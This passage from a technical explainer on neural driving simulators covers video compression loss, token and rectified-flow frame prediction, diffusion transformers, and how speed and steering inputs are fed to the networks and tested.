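Goff and colleagues measured the loss from compression by encoding and decoding real frames without predicting anything. The decoded frames had an error of 0.148 on LPIPS, a score that compares image features and is zero for identical pictures. A network that estimates the car's motion from video misjudged the car's speed by 0.46 metres per second on the original frames and by 0.59 on the decoded ones. Even a simulator that predicted every latent perfectly would have these errors.

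Small and distant objects are the most likely to be lost in compression. In a frame 256 pixels wide from a camera with a 60-degree field of view, a car 1.8 metres wide and 50 metres away is eight pixels wide. At the same distance, a traffic-light lamp 30 centimetres across is 1.3 pixels wide, and a lane line 15 centimetres wide is less than one. The four numbers that encode the lamp's 8-by-8 block must also encode the pole, the sky and anything else in the block. A wide lens offsets part of the gain from a larger frame. At 1,280 pixels and 120 degrees, the same lamp is two to four pixels wide, depending on the lens.

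As with the bullets in the Atari games, the training loss barely penalises the compressor for failing to preserve the lamp. If the decoder left it out and got every colour value there completely wrong, the mean squared error over the small frame would rise by about 0.00004. Shifting every pixel by less than two of 256 brightness levels would raise the error by the same amount. An adversarial loss sharpens the picture but does not solve this, because a sharp lamp in the wrong colour also looks real.

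Frame predictors have the same weakness. The simulator in *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* counters it by giving extra weight to positions inside the bounding boxes of other road users, but this does not help with traffic signals or lane markings.

A direct test would run a signal detector on frames before and after compression and sort the results by distance. NVIDIA's comparison of two decoders comes close for lane lines. Replacing the original decoder of *NVIDIA OmniDreams* with a faster one had these effects:

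| Measure | Original decoder | Fast decoder |
|---|---|---|
| FVD (lower is better) | 24.8 | 45.4 |
| Vehicle detection (higher is better) | 0.400 | 0.376 |
| Lane-line detection (higher is better) | 0.828 | 0.813 |
| Sideways error of distant lane lines (lower is better) | 0.313 | 0.352 |

The detector found nearly as many lane lines as before, but placed the distant ones an eighth less accurately. The comparison has no matching figure for nearby lines, so it does not prove that distance caused the loss of accuracy. It also shows that FVD is a poor guide to how much useful detail was lost, since FVD rose by 83 per cent while vehicle detection fell by only 6 per cent. An earlier training stage of the same model had a better FVD, 31.7, but a vehicle detection score of only 0.221.

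Compressors also handle fast motion poorly, especially when they merge several frames. *GAIA-2* merges eight frames into one latent, and at 25 frames per second, a car moving at 20 metres per second travels more than six metres in that time. *DriveLaW* (2025), a simulator and planner that compresses video by a factor of 32 in each spatial direction and eight in time, has visible distortions when the car or nearby traffic moves quickly, and these also appear in the generated video. In tests on general video, *Latent-Compressed Variational Autoencoder for Video Diffusion Models* (2026) reports clearly larger errors for clips with fast motion than for clips full of fine texture. These were different clips, so motion may not be the only cause.

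Newer decoders lose less quality for the same gain in speed. One version in *LightVAE* (2026) decodes almost three times as fast as the original, with 99.5 per cent of its score on a general video benchmark. That score may not fall noticeably if a detail as small as a traffic light is missing from the decoded frames.

Whether the lost detail matters depends on the driving policy. For *openpilot 0.10*, comma.ai trained a policy on frames that had passed through its compressor and concluded that the loss was negligible and did not make the policy worse. The release notes give no figures, and the result applies to one driver-assistance system with a mild compressor. A policy that has to read a signal 50 metres away in more heavily compressed frames would need its own test.

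## Predicting the next frame

After the compressor turns the recent camera frames into latents, a second network, the frame predictor, produces the latent of the next frame. In 2016, comma.ai's recurrent network gave a single best guess, but current predictors sample one of several possible next frames. Hu and colleagues demonstrated this by starting *GAIA-1* repeatedly from the same short video, in which a white vehicle and the ego vehicle were in each other's way. In one run, the white vehicle reversed to let the ego vehicle through, and in another, the ego vehicle slowed and gave way.

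### Why a single best guess is blurred

Suppose a dark car ahead is about to pass an obstacle, and in similar recordings half the drivers went left and half went right. Take three pixels across the road, with 0 for the dark car and 1 for bright asphalt. The next frame is either (0, 1, 1) or (1, 1, 0). The table gives the sum of the squared errors for three predictions:

| Prediction | Car goes left | Car goes right | Average error |
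|---|---|---|---|
| Car on the left (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Car on the right (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean of the two (0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under squared error, the best prediction is always the conditional mean, the average of all outcomes that fit the input. Here that average shows two half-transparent cars, yet it has the lowest error, as the grey lane dashes did in the 2016 autoencoder. More data or a larger network would not help, because even a perfect predictor would output this average.

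Averaging latents can produce a sharp frame of a situation that none of the recorded drivers was in. Suppose one number in the latent gives the car's sideways position, with −1 for left of an obstacle and +1 for right of it. Their mean is 0, which may decode into a clear picture of a car heading straight for the obstacle. In a rollout, the simulator would then continue from that frame.

To avoid averaging possible outcomes, the predictor has to represent several of them and pick one at random. Developers have done this mainly by predicting probabilities for discrete image tokens or by turning random noise into a frame.

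### Predicting tokens

The frame predictor in *GAIA-1* is a transformer, the type of network behind language models. It takes in all the tokens so far and outputs a probability for each of the 8,192 possible next tokens. A program draws one of them, adds it to the input and repeats this until it has all 576 tokens of the frame.

In the example of the car and the obstacle, the transformer might give "car" and "road" a probability of 0.5 each at the left-hand position. If the program samples "car", that token becomes part of the input for the rest of the frame. The transformer can then give "road" nearly all the probability at the right-hand position, so the frame almost certainly contains exactly one car.

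Training minimises the cross-entropy loss:

*L* = −Σ log *p*(recorded token | earlier tokens, text and actions)

If the transformer gave the recorded token a probability of 0.9, that token adds 0.11 to the loss. At a probability of 0.5 it adds 0.69, and at 0.01 it adds 4.6. If two tokens are equally common in the same situation, the transformer gets the lowest expected loss by giving each a probability of 0.5. Choosing a third token between them does not lower the expected loss.

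The video also depends on how the program picks each token. When Hu and colleagues always took the most probable token, the video got stuck in a repeating loop. Drawing from all possible tokens sometimes produced a very unlikely one, and the frames that followed moved away from anything in the training data. They therefore drew from only the 50 most probable tokens, which made the generated tokens about as predictable as those of real images.

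The frame predictor has 6.5 billion weights, compared with 0.3 billion for the tokenizer. Each time step adds 32 text tokens and two action tokens to the 576 image tokens, so a training example of 26 frames contains 15,860 tokens. Training the frame predictor took 15 days on 64 A100 graphics processors.

The main disadvantage is that generation is slow, because the transformer must run 576 times in sequence for each frame. At 6.25 frames per second, that makes 3,600 runs for one second of video. The decoder then fills in the missing frames to reach 25 per second.

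### Turning noise into a frame

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in several steps. Most of the driving simulators discussed here use a version called rectified flow. In the formulas below, the noise level τ is 0 for a clean latent and 1 for pure noise.

To create a training example, a program takes the latent *x* of the recorded next frame, draws noise ε of the same size from a standard normal distribution and mixes the two:

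*x*(τ) = (1 − τ)*x* + τε

The network receives *x*(τ), the noise level, the earlier frames and the car's motion. It has to predict the velocity, which is the direction from the clean latent to the noise:

*v* = ε − *x*

The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and the true velocity. For a single number with *x* = 1, ε = −0.4 and τ = 0.25, the noisy value is 0.65 and the true velocity is −1.4. If the network predicts −1.1, the squared error is 0.09. Goff and colleagues draw τ so that half of its values lie between about 0.34 and 0.66, which means the network trains mostly on latents that are roughly half noise.

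To generate a frame, the program starts with pure noise at τ = 1 and follows the predicted velocity *v̂* backwards in steps of size δ until τ reaches 0:

*x*(τ − δ) = *x*(τ) − δ*v̂*

*Orbis* (Mousakhan, Mittal and colleagues, 2025), a simulator from the University of Freiburg, uses these formulas with 30 steps per frame. The comma.ai simulator takes 15. Its network learns the velocity with the opposite sign, so its program adds where *Orbis* subtracts. Older diffusion models mix data and noise along a curved path, and their networks usually predict the noise rather than the velocity.

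### Three steps with one number

Take again the latent number that is −1 if the car goes left and +1 if it goes right, with equal probability. In such a simple case, the best possible prediction has an exact formula. Given the noisy number *x*(τ), the average of the two positions, weighted by how probable each one now is, equals

*x̂* = tanh((1 − τ)*x*(τ) / τ²)

and the best velocity is *v̂* = (*x*(τ) − *x̂*) / τ. Starting from a random draw of 0.6, three steps of one third give:

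| Noise level τ | Noisy number *x*(τ) | Weighted average *x̂* | Velocity *v̂* | Number after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 2/3 | 0.400 | 0.291 | 0.163 | 0.346 |
| 1/3 | 0.346 | 0.969 | −1.870 | 0.969 |

The car ends up almost exactly on the right. A starting value of −0.6 would have put it on the left, at −0.969. The random starting value therefore determines which of the two futures the result is close to.

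This works even though the network again learns by squared error, because the network averages only over outcomes that fit the noisy latent it receives. The best velocity is still a conditional mean, as *Learning Anisotropic Prediction Targets for Flow Models* (2026) notes. At τ = 1 the latent is pure noise, so both outcomes are equally probable and their average is 0. At τ = 1/3, a latent value of 0.346 would rarely come from a car on the left, so the average is already close to +1.

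The number of steps matters for the same reason. A single step from 0.6 to τ = 0 would land on 0, the mean that the method is meant to avoid. Three steps are too few for some starting values. A start of 0.1 ends at 0.34, which puts the car between the two positions. With 15 steps, the same start ends at 1.00. *Root-Selecting Fixed-Point Inversion for Rectified Flows via Trajectory Straightness* (2026) explains the general case. Each noisy latent lies on the straight lines between many pairs of data and noise, and averaging over these pairs bends the path that the sampler must follow, so long straight steps depart from it. Simulators that generate frames in one or two steps need further training to compensate.

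### Tokens compared with continuous latents

To compare the two approaches directly, Mousakhan and colleagues built a compressor that can output either tokens or continuous numbers, and trained a predictor for each. Their token predictor fills in a frame over several rounds, fixing many tokens at a time, whereas *GAIA-1* predicts them one by one. In small-scale tests with three compressor designs, the token predictor's FVD ranged from 533 to 1,331, while the FVD of the continuous predictor, which uses rectified flow, stayed between 240 and 249.

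The token predictor tended to copy tokens from the previous frame. It repeated them at about 45 per cent of positions, compared with 29 per cent in real video, and failed to reproduce small movements of objects. A distant car that moves by two pixels may not change its token at all, so repeating the old token is often the safest prediction. Changes to the training reduced the copying but did not stop it.

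The experiment does not settle how a predictor like the one in *GAIA-1* would compare. The survey by He and colleagues describes diffusion and flow matching, the family of methods that includes rectified flow, as now the dominant approaches to video generation.

### The diffusion transformer

The network that predicts the velocity is usually a diffusion transformer. It cuts the latent into patches, small blocks that can span several frames, and converts each patch into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these lists, and the last layer outputs a velocity for every number in the latent. The layers also take the noise level and the car's motion as inputs.

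Patches exchange information through attention. For each patch, a layer computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the patch's query with the keys of other patches and converts the results into weights that add up to 1. The patch then receives the weighted sum of the other patches' values. A patch showing the back of a car can therefore receive information about the lane markings next to the car and about the car's earlier positions, which reveal its speed.

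Comparing every patch with every other one takes a lot of computation. Six frames of 576 patches each contain 3,456 patches, or 11.9 million pairs. Many networks therefore alternate between two kinds of layer. In one, each patch attends only to patches in its own frame, and in the other, only to patches at the same position in other frames. This requires 2.0 million comparisons, about a sixth as many. But a moving car changes position between frames, so information about it has to pass through at least two layers.

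A frame predictor also needs a causal mask, which sets the attention weights for later frames to zero. Patches in the third frame of a clip can attend to frames one, two and three, but not frame four. Without the mask, a network could copy information about the third frame from the fourth during training, but it would not have that information in a real rollout.

The mask also saves computation because earlier frames never depend on later ones. Their keys and values stay the same when a new frame arrives, so the program can store and reuse them. comma.ai uses its mask only for this purpose. Its simulator receives one extra second of recorded video from after the simulated stretch, which the program places at the beginning of the input, where the mask does not hide it.

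### Whole clips and single frames

General video generators usually produce a clip all at once. Every frame starts as noise, the network removes the noise from all of them together, and patches attend to both earlier and later frames. This helps keep the clip consistent, but a driver can't intervene partway through, because the network needs all the actions before it starts in order to generate the right motion. If a driving policy decides to brake two seconds into a four-second clip, the remaining two seconds already show the car driving on.

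Early frames can also reveal later actions. If the list of actions includes hard braking in the third second, a whole-clip network may put a pedestrian at the kerb in the first second, because a pedestrian usually appears before hard braking in the recordings. In a real drive, cause and effect are reversed, since the policy brakes because it has detected the pedestrian.

Frame-by-frame generation splits the probability of a clip into a chain:

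*p*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ) = *p*(*x*₁) × *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) × … × *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

The simulator finishes one frame before it begins the next, so each factor can include an action the policy has just chosen. The same formula works for groups of frames, called chunks, but the policy then waits longer between actions. The four-camera version of *NVIDIA OmniDreams* generates 16 frames per chunk, twice as many as the single-camera version. *Orbis 2* (Mittal, Mousakhan and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two predictors. The first takes the action and predicts a coarse description of the scene half a second ahead. The second fills in the five detailed frames that lead up to it. A new steering command can therefore take effect twice per second.

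Developers often convert a whole-clip generator into a frame-by-frame one. *Vid2World* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) converted a general video model with 1.4 billion weights. The attention layers needed only a causal mask, which hides later frames. The convolution layers were harder to convert because they combine each frame with its neighbours using fixed weights, some of which apply to later frames. Huang and colleagues moved those weights to past frames, assuming that image features change linearly over short periods.

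The converted network also needs new training. A whole-clip generator has only processed clips in which every frame is equally noisy, whereas a frame predictor receives clean past frames and one noisy new frame. Huang and colleagues therefore gave each frame its own random noise level during training, a method called diffusion forcing. NVIDIA converted its own video model in the same way. This took a great deal of training, and NVIDIA's annotated driving dataset was too small for it, so the company used the larger of its two datasets.

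### Starting from a general video model

Many simulators from 2025 and 2026 begin as models trained on video of all kinds. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* starts from NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict 2.5, and *DriveLaW* starts from LTX-Video. Waymo's simulator builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. Lingbot-World, which generates scenes in response to camera movements, builds on Wan, a family of open video models from Alibaba.

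Cosmos is meant to be adapted in this way. NVIDIA openly released versions with 4 to 14 billion weights, along with a sample model fine-tuned to generate views from several car sensors. Its successor, Cosmos 3, comes with software for further training, and NVIDIA's *10M Downloads and Counting* lists self-driving cars as one of the uses.

One reason to start from a general model is that driving logs contain few examples of many things a car may encounter. NVIDIA mentions storms and a mattress on the roof of a car. Another reason is that training takes less computation. *Is Energy Guidance All You Need?* (2026) describes turning a pretrained video model into a driving simulator by training only 88 million weights for about 22,000 steps on a single graphics processor. Most of the original weights stayed fixed, and training adjusted small tables of weights added alongside them. The new modules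 started at zero, so the network initially generated the same video as the pretrained model.

According to *MAD* (Rahimi, Gerard and colleagues, 2026), general video models generate realistic pictures but do not reliably reproduce the structured motion of traffic. *MAD* therefore first trains the model on simplified videos in which road users appear as skeletons, so that it learns motion separately from appearance. A second stage adds the realistic appearance.

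It is harder to establish whether general pretraining makes a better simulator. Mittal and colleagues compared several models on six-second rollouts from two driving datasets, nuPlan and Waymo. Vista and GEM are earlier simulators derived from Stable Video Diffusion, a general video model, while both Orbis predictors were trained only on driving video. The last column shows the average rise in FVD from one four-second stretch of a longer rollout to the next. Lower values are better in every column.

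| Model | Starting point | FVD, nuPlan | FVD, Waymo | FVD, nuPlan turns | Rise in FVD, nuPlan turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vista | General video | 290 | 351 | 353 | 435 |
| GEM | General video | 348 | 219 | 319 | 258 |
| Cosmos 2.5 | General video | 68 | 116 | 126 | 189 |
| Orbis | Driving only | 132 | 181 | 239 | 100 |
| Orbis 2 | Driving only | 99 | 98 | 188 | 46 |

The first Orbis model, which has 469 million weights and was trained on 280 hours of video, did better than Vista and GEM in every column of the table. Mousakhan and colleagues suspect that pretraining on general video can leave a model with kinds of motion that do not suit driving, such as cars that slide sideways or jitter, but they could not confirm this. Cosmos 2.5 had the best scores on nuPlan, although its video deteriorated four times as fast as that of Orbis 2. It is also twice as large as Orbis 2 and was trained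 on more than three times as much driving video, so the effect of general video cannot be separated from the effects of size and driving data in this table.

A fairer test trains the same network with and without pretraining. Huang and colleagues did this for robot video and got far worse results without pretraining. *DriveWAM* (2026) reports such a test for a driving policy built on a video model, and found that general pretraining helped only when the policy was still trained to predict video. The full version, which started from pretrained weights and learned to predict both driving video and paths, did best. Trained from scratch, the policy planned paths that were off by 1.10 metres on average over four seconds. When it started from pretrained weights but learned to predict only paths, the error was 1.23 metres.

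*DriveLaW* shows how much driving video adds to a general model. On a planning test, the attached planner scored 85.9 out of 100 with no driving video, 87.0 with 76,000 driving samples, 87.8 with 3.8 million and 89.1 with 7.6 million. Like the figures from *DriveWAM*, these scores measure how useful the network's internal features are for planning, so they are only indirect evidence about the video it generates.

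### What larger models gain

Hu and colleagues tested whether they could predict the performance of a large frame predictor from smaller ones. They trained models with between 650,000 and 650 million weights, and fitted a curve to the loss on streets that were not in the training data:

loss = *c* + (*C*/*a*)^*b*

*C* is the amount of computation, estimated as six operations per weight for every training token, and *a*, *b* and *c* are fitted numbers. With a negative *b*, the second term shrinks as computation grows, while *c* stays the same however large the model becomes. The curve accurately predicted the final loss of the predictor with 6.5 billion weights, although none of the smaller models used more than a twentieth of its computation. By the same estimate, the full training run took about 8 × 10²¹ operations. Hu and colleagues concluded that more data and computation would bring substantial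 gains.

Goff and colleagues trained diffusion transformers with 250 million, 500 million and one billion weights on 400,000 one-minute segments. They also trained the middle size on 100,000 and 200,000 segments. They fed each simulator its own output along with the recorded actions, and compared the generated frames with the recorded ones using LPIPS. The scores improved with model size and amount of data. They used the model with 500 million weights for their remaining experiments, including training driving policies.

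LPIPS penalizes a simulator for generating a plausible future that differs from the recorded one. If the car ahead turned left in the log, for example, an equally plausible right turn counts as an error. The extra second of later video in comma.ai's input reduces this problem because it limits how far a rollout can depart from the recording.

Size is also a poor guide to video quality when the designs differ. Orbis 2 has 1.07 billion weights and took less than 8,000 hours of processor time to train on H100 chips, while the frame predictor in *GAIA-1* took about 23,000 hours on the older A100. Mittal and colleagues also trained two versions of Orbis 2 with the same size, data and computation, but used diffusion forcing at the start of training in only one. This more than halved how fast the video deteriorated, from 107 to 48 FVD points per four-second stretch.

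## Speed and steering as inputs, and whether the model obeys them

A driving policy outputs a speed and a steering angle, but the next camera frame depends on the camera's new position and direction. In some simulators, a separate vehicle model converts the action into a movement and passes it to the frame predictor. In others, the frame predictor must learn this conversion from driving logs. Either kind can generate a convincing road while moving the camera by the wrong amount.

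### From steering angle to movement

A common vehicle model is the bicycle model, which replaces the two front wheels with one and the two rear wheels with one. Let *L* be the wheelbase (the distance between the axles), *v* the speed and δ the angle of the front wheel. If the tyres roll without slipping sideways, the car follows a circle of radius

*R* = *L* / tan δ

The curvature κ of the path is 1/*R*, and the car's heading changes at a rate of *v*κ.

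With a wheelbase of 2.7 metres and the front wheels turned by 1 degree, the turning radius *R* is about 155 metres. At 20 metres per second, the heading changes by 7.4 degrees in one second, and the car ends up *R*(1 − cos 7.4°), or about 1.3 metres, to the side of its original line. At 10 metres per second, the same angle moves it only 32 centimetres to the side in one second. The sideways distance grows with the square of both the speed and the time.

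Steering changes the picture mainly by rotating the camera. After a fifth of a second, one step in comma.ai's simulator, the car in the example has turned by 1.5 degrees and moved 5 centimetres sideways. In a frame 256 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, the turn shifts distant objects by almost six pixels. The sideways movement shifts a lane line 10 metres ahead by about one pixel, and a line 50 metres ahead by a quarter of a pixel. An error in the car's position within the lane is therefore much harder to detect from one frame to the next than an error in its heading.

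The bicycle model leaves out the limits of tyre grip. Following the circle of 155-metre radius at 20 metres per second requires a sideways acceleration of *v*²/*R*, or 2.6 metres per second squared. Tyres on dry asphalt can supply about three times as much, but on ice the car would slide towards the outside of the curve. The model also leaves out the delay in real steering.

### Steering angle, path or map as input

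The 2016 comma.ai simulator took raw logged speed and steering angle as inputs. These are easy to record, but how much a given steering angle turns the car depends on the car. A car with a longer wheelbase turns less at the same front-wheel angle, and the ratio between steering-wheel angle and front-wheel angle also varies. A network trained on one model of car learns how that car steers as well as what the road looks like.

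Curvature avoids this problem, because a circle with a radius of 155 metres is the same path for every car. Russell and colleagues use speed and curvature as the action in *GAIA-2*. The curvatures range from 0.0001 to 0.1 per metre, which means radii from 10 kilometres down to 10 metres. If a program simply divided them by the maximum, almost all motorway driving would end up very close to zero. *GAIA-2* therefore uses a logarithmic scale:

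symlog(*y*) = sign(*y*) × log(1 + *s*|*y*|) / log(1 + *s*|*y*_max|)

For curvature, *s* is 1,000. The effect is largest for gentle bends:

| Radius | Curvature per metre | Divided by the maximum | Logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 m | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.09 |
| 155 m | 0.0065 | 0.065 | 0.44 |
| 10 m | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

A steering error that puts a car on a 2,000-metre circle can take it over the lane line within a few seconds. On the logarithmic scale, the network receives that error as 9 per cent of the maximum, compared with half a per cent on a linear scale. *X-World*, from the carmaker XPeng, uses the same logarithmic scale and adds the car's roll and pitch as inputs, because they tilt the camera.

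Goff and colleagues give comma.ai's simulator only the car's next position and orientation, not the steering command. Their policy outputs a desired curvature and acceleration, and a vehicle model that also accounts for delayed steering and wind uses these to compute the position and orientation. comma.ai can therefore change the vehicle model, for example to imitate a car with slower steering, without retraining the simulator. This is useful because the company's software runs on many makes of car.

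Other simulators take a whole planned path. *DriVerse* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a single image and a path, and converts the path into two forms that a general video model can use more easily than coordinates. The first is text. A program divides the horizontal plane into 12 clock directions of 30 degrees each and writes the direction of each stretch of the path into the prompt. A car on the 155-metre circle can therefore drive for several seconds before the word changes.

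For finer detail, the program places fixed anchor points in the 3D space around the car and calculates where each would appear in every future frame if the car followed the path. It draws their movements as coloured trails, which a control module feeds to the video model. When Li and colleagues replaced both forms with a simple drawing of the path on the image, the average path error over eight seconds rose from 1.68 to 3.25 metres.

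*NVIDIA OmniDreams* goes further and does most of the geometry outside the network. A program moves the ego vehicle, then draws the lane lines, crosswalks, signs and boxes around other road users as they would look from the camera's new position. The frame predictor turns this drawing into a realistic picture. It does not have to learn how far a lane line moves at a given steering angle, because the line has already moved in the drawing. However, the simulator needs a detailed map and the position of every road user at every moment, while a neural network that takes only speed and curvature can start from any recorded clip.

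### How the input enters the network

The simplest way to give the model speed and steering is concatenation, which copies each action value to every position of the image grid and adds the copies to the image data as extra channels. The first layer of the network then adds a weighted sum of the action values to its features, the internal numbers that describe what is at each position.

Feature-wise scaling and shifting, also known as FiLM, gives the action a multiplying effect. A small network converts the action into a scale γ and a shift β for each type of feature *h*, and the main network replaces *h* with

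(1 + γ)*h* + β

Suppose a feature is 0.8 at the edge of a lane line and 0 on plain asphalt. Concatenation might add 0.3 at both positions, giving 1.1 and 0.3. The difference is still 0.8, and only later layers can make it depend on the action. Scaling with γ = 0.5 and β = −0.1 gives 1.1 and −0.1, so the action has increased the difference to 1.2 and made the network respond more strongly to the lane line.

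Diffusion transformers usually apply this method as adaptive layer normalisation. Each layer brings a patch's numbers to a standard mean and spread, then scales and shifts them by amounts that depend on the action. comma.ai's simulator calculates these amounts separately for each frame from the sum of the encoded vehicle position, the time of the frame and the noise level.

With cross-attention, image patches attend to a separate list of inputs instead of to each other. This suits inputs that each describe one part of the scene. For example, a patch showing a junction can attend to the bounding box of a cyclist crossing it and give little weight to that of a parked van. *X-World* uses cross-attention for road users and lane lines, and adaptive layer normalisation for the ego vehicle's action.

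*GAIA-2* (Russell et al.) compared adaptive layer normalisation with cross-attention for feeding the action into the model, and found adaptive layer normalisation more accurate. The paper attributes this to the ego vehicle's movement changing every part of the picture. Adaptive layer normalisation passes the action to every position automatically, whereas with cross-attention the model has to learn to retrieve it for each patch.

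Developers can also strengthen an input after training. For this, the training program sometimes leaves the input out, so the network learns to predict with and without it. When generating video, the program computes both predictions and exaggerates the difference:

*v* = *v*_without + *g*(*v*_with − *v*_without)

Classifier-free guidance multiplies an input's influence on the prediction by a factor *g*, so *g* = 1 gives the ordinary prediction and *g* = 2 doubles the influence. It requires two predictions per step, one with the input and one without. Russell and colleagues normally leave it off, but set *g* between 2 and 20 for unusual scenes. *X-World* applies it to lane lines and road boundaries, because the video has to match their positions more strictly than it matches other inputs.

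### Why a network can do without the action

A network can predict recorded driving well while making little use of the action, because earlier frames often reveal it. If those frames show the car turning at 7 degrees per second, it will almost certainly still be turning at about that rate a fifth of a second later. The network can extrapolate that motion, and the action then removes only a small part of the remaining error.

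A simulator that continues the earlier movement instead of following the speed and steering inputs fails in closed loop as soon as the policy departs from what the human driver did. If the policy brakes, the next frames show a car that has not slowed down, and a policy trained on those frames learns that braking has no effect.

The training loss does not show whether the model's predictions depend on the speed and steering inputs, because in a driving log the recorded action is nearly the same as the one implied by the earlier frames. To find out, a tester has to keep the past frames the same and change the action.

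### Giving a trained network the wrong action

Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo (2026), in *Does the Action Matter?*, ran this kind of test on networks that forecast segmentation maps rather than video. These maps label each pixel as road, car, pole and so on. The networks were small, with about 13 million weights, which made it practical to train each version three times.

Each network received four past maps, the speed and turning rate at those moments, and the average speed and turning rate until the next map. It predicted the map 0.18 seconds ahead, then used its own output to predict two more, reaching 0.54 seconds. One version left out the action input, one added it by concatenation, and one added it by scaling and shifting. Training was otherwise the same.

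Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo then replaced only the future action. The table shows the accuracy at 0.54 seconds on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes with hand-labelled maps. The score for each class is the number of pixels that both the forecast and the true map assign to that class, divided by the number that either assigns to it. These scores are averaged over all classes, and a perfect forecast gets 100.

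| Future action supplied | No action input | Concatenation | Scaling and shifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| True action | 57.0 | 59.1 | 59.5 |
| True speed, no turning | 57.0 | 52.1 | 51.0 |
| Average action in the training data | 57.0 | 49.2 | 42.4 |
| Standing still | 57.0 | 47.2 | 42.4 |
| Action from another drive | 57.0 | 44.4 | 36.3 |

Giving the model the true action raised accuracy by at most 2.5 points, while giving it a wrong one lowered accuracy by up to 23.2. When the action came from another drive, accuracy fell 1.6 times as much with scaling and shifting as with concatenation, although the two methods differed by only 0.3 points with the true action. Two simulators can therefore score almost the same on recorded drives but respond very differently once a policy leaves the recorded path.

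Forecasts of thin objects improved most when the model was given the true action. With scaling and shifting, the score rose by 10.1 points for poles, 7.6 for traffic lights and 7.1 for traffic signs. A small error in the predicted camera movement is enough to move a forecast pole off the real one, whereas a forecast road is wide enough to still overlap the real road.

On a second dataset, BDD100K, the true action added at most 0.6 points and a wrong one subtracted up to 7.0. The ratio between the two input methods was again 1.6. Turns are rarer in BDD100K, where the car turned by less than about 3 degrees per second in 90 per cent of the test samples, compared with 81 per cent on Cityscapes. The turning rates came from a GPS receiver that took one reading per second, so poor labels may also have contributed to the weaker effect.

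The training data strongly affected how much a network depended on the action. When given a wrong action, a network trained on Cityscapes and tested on BDD100K lost 13.4 points, while one trained on BDD100K and tested on Cityscapes lost only 7.8.

Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo also built an artificial street scene in which the future action differed from the past one in 70 per cent of samples. Supplying the true action raised the score from 60 to as much as 88, and supplying a wrong one lowered it by about 30 points with both input methods. The score of a control network trained on randomly swapped actions changed by at most 0.02 points, which confirms that the test can detect a network that ignores its input. The difference between the two input methods on real data therefore seems to arise when most of the action can be inferred from earlier frames.

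These results are evidence against the view that training on logs always produces a network that ignores actions, because every version with an action input came to depend on it. They do not prove that the networks responded correctly. An action from another drive can be physically impossible, such as a high speed right after a standstill, and part of the drop in scores may come from this contradiction. Removing the turn or supplying the average action gives the network more ordinary values, and scores still fell by 7 to 17 points on Cityscapes. Nobody has tested whether the same holds for video simulators, which are much larger and run for many seconds.

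### Measuring movement in generated video

To check whether a video simulator obeys its speed and steering inputs, a tester needs a program that estimates the car's movement from the generated frames, like the one used on DriveGAN. The program's errors limit what the test can detect.

Goff and colleagues tested the small sideways movements that matter for lane keeping. They commanded a smooth shift of half a metre to the left or right over 25 frames (five seconds), and then let the simulator bring the car back. A network called Pose Net estimated the movement in the generated video. On average over 1,500 rollouts, the car moved in the commanded direction but did not cover the full distance.

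Pose Net could account for part of the shortfall. On real video, its estimate of sideways speed is off by 0.042 metres per second on average, while a shift of half a metre in five seconds requires an average sideways speed of only 0.1 metres per second. It also misplaces lane lines by 16 centimetres. Averaging over 1,500 rollouts cancels random errors, but not a consistent tendency to underestimate. The compressor is a less likely cause, because encoding and decoding real frames hardly changes either error.

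The extra second of later video in the simulator's input may also contribute, since it shows the car on the human driver's path. Goff and colleagues include this video because it draws a rollout back towards good driving, an effect they call recovery pressure. The same effect could weaken the simulator's response to commands that steer the car off that path.

*ACT-Bench* (Arai, Ishihara and colleagues, 2024) tested a wider range of commands. It used 2,286 pairs, each combining a short nuScenes clip with a path for a manoeuvre such as curving left, stopping or accelerating. It also trained a network to name the manoeuvre and estimate the path from a few seconds of video. On real clips, the network named 94 per cent of manoeuvres correctly, and its paths were off by 0.81 metres on average.

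Vista, the simulator derived from Stable Video Diffusion, produced video showing the commanded manoeuvre in only 31 per cent of cases. Terra, which Arai and colleagues modelled on *GAIA-1*, did so in 44 per cent. The average path error was 4.5 metres for Vista and 4.0 metres for Terra. On curves, Vista's car drove too straight, while Terra's followed the commanded bend or turned more sharply.

Part of Vista's low score comes from how it accepts commands. It takes one action for each round of 22 frames, or 2.2 seconds, whereas Terra takes a new one at every frame. In one Vista example, the car drives almost straight for a whole round, then jerks right when the next begins. Telling the ego vehicle to stop also stopped the car ahead in some cases, which is an error in how a simulator treats other road users.

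Path errors are hard to interpret on their own because they combine errors in steering and speed. At 20 metres per second, a car that drives 10 per cent too slowly is eight metres behind after four seconds, even if it stays in its lane. This may explain why Terra had a slightly larger average error than Vista on left-hand curves, 3.82 metres against 3.59, even though its turns followed the instructions more closely. Arai and colleagues note that Terra had trouble covering the right distance.

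Li and colleagues compared *DriVerse* with Vista over 15 seconds and found an average path error of 2.10 metres for *DriVerse* and 3.72 metres for Vista. In drives where the heading changed by more than 40 degrees, the errors were 4.65 and 8.48 metres. Li and colleagues attribute Vista's weakness in turns to a training set dominated by straight driving.

Most of the advantage in sharp turns came from how *DriVerse* extends a video. Each new stretch normally continues from the last generated frame, but if fewer than 60 per cent of the anchor points are still in view, the program goes back to the frame where this first happened and continues from there. Without this rule, the error in sharp turns was 7.54 metres. The scoring also fails to detect a car that drives at the wrong speed throughout. A single camera does not reveal absolute distances, so the scoring program rescales the estimated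 path to fit the commanded one.

### Speed, steering and grip measured separately

In *VehDyn*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) measured speed and steering separately, along with the effect of road grip. They connected CARLA's graphics to CarSim, a program that calculates tyre forces and suspension movement in detail. Their dataset contains every combination of five vehicles, four levels of grip, three manoeuvres, four speeds, 14 scenes and three positions of the sun. Two clips can therefore differ in grip alone, which hardly ever happens in recorded driving.

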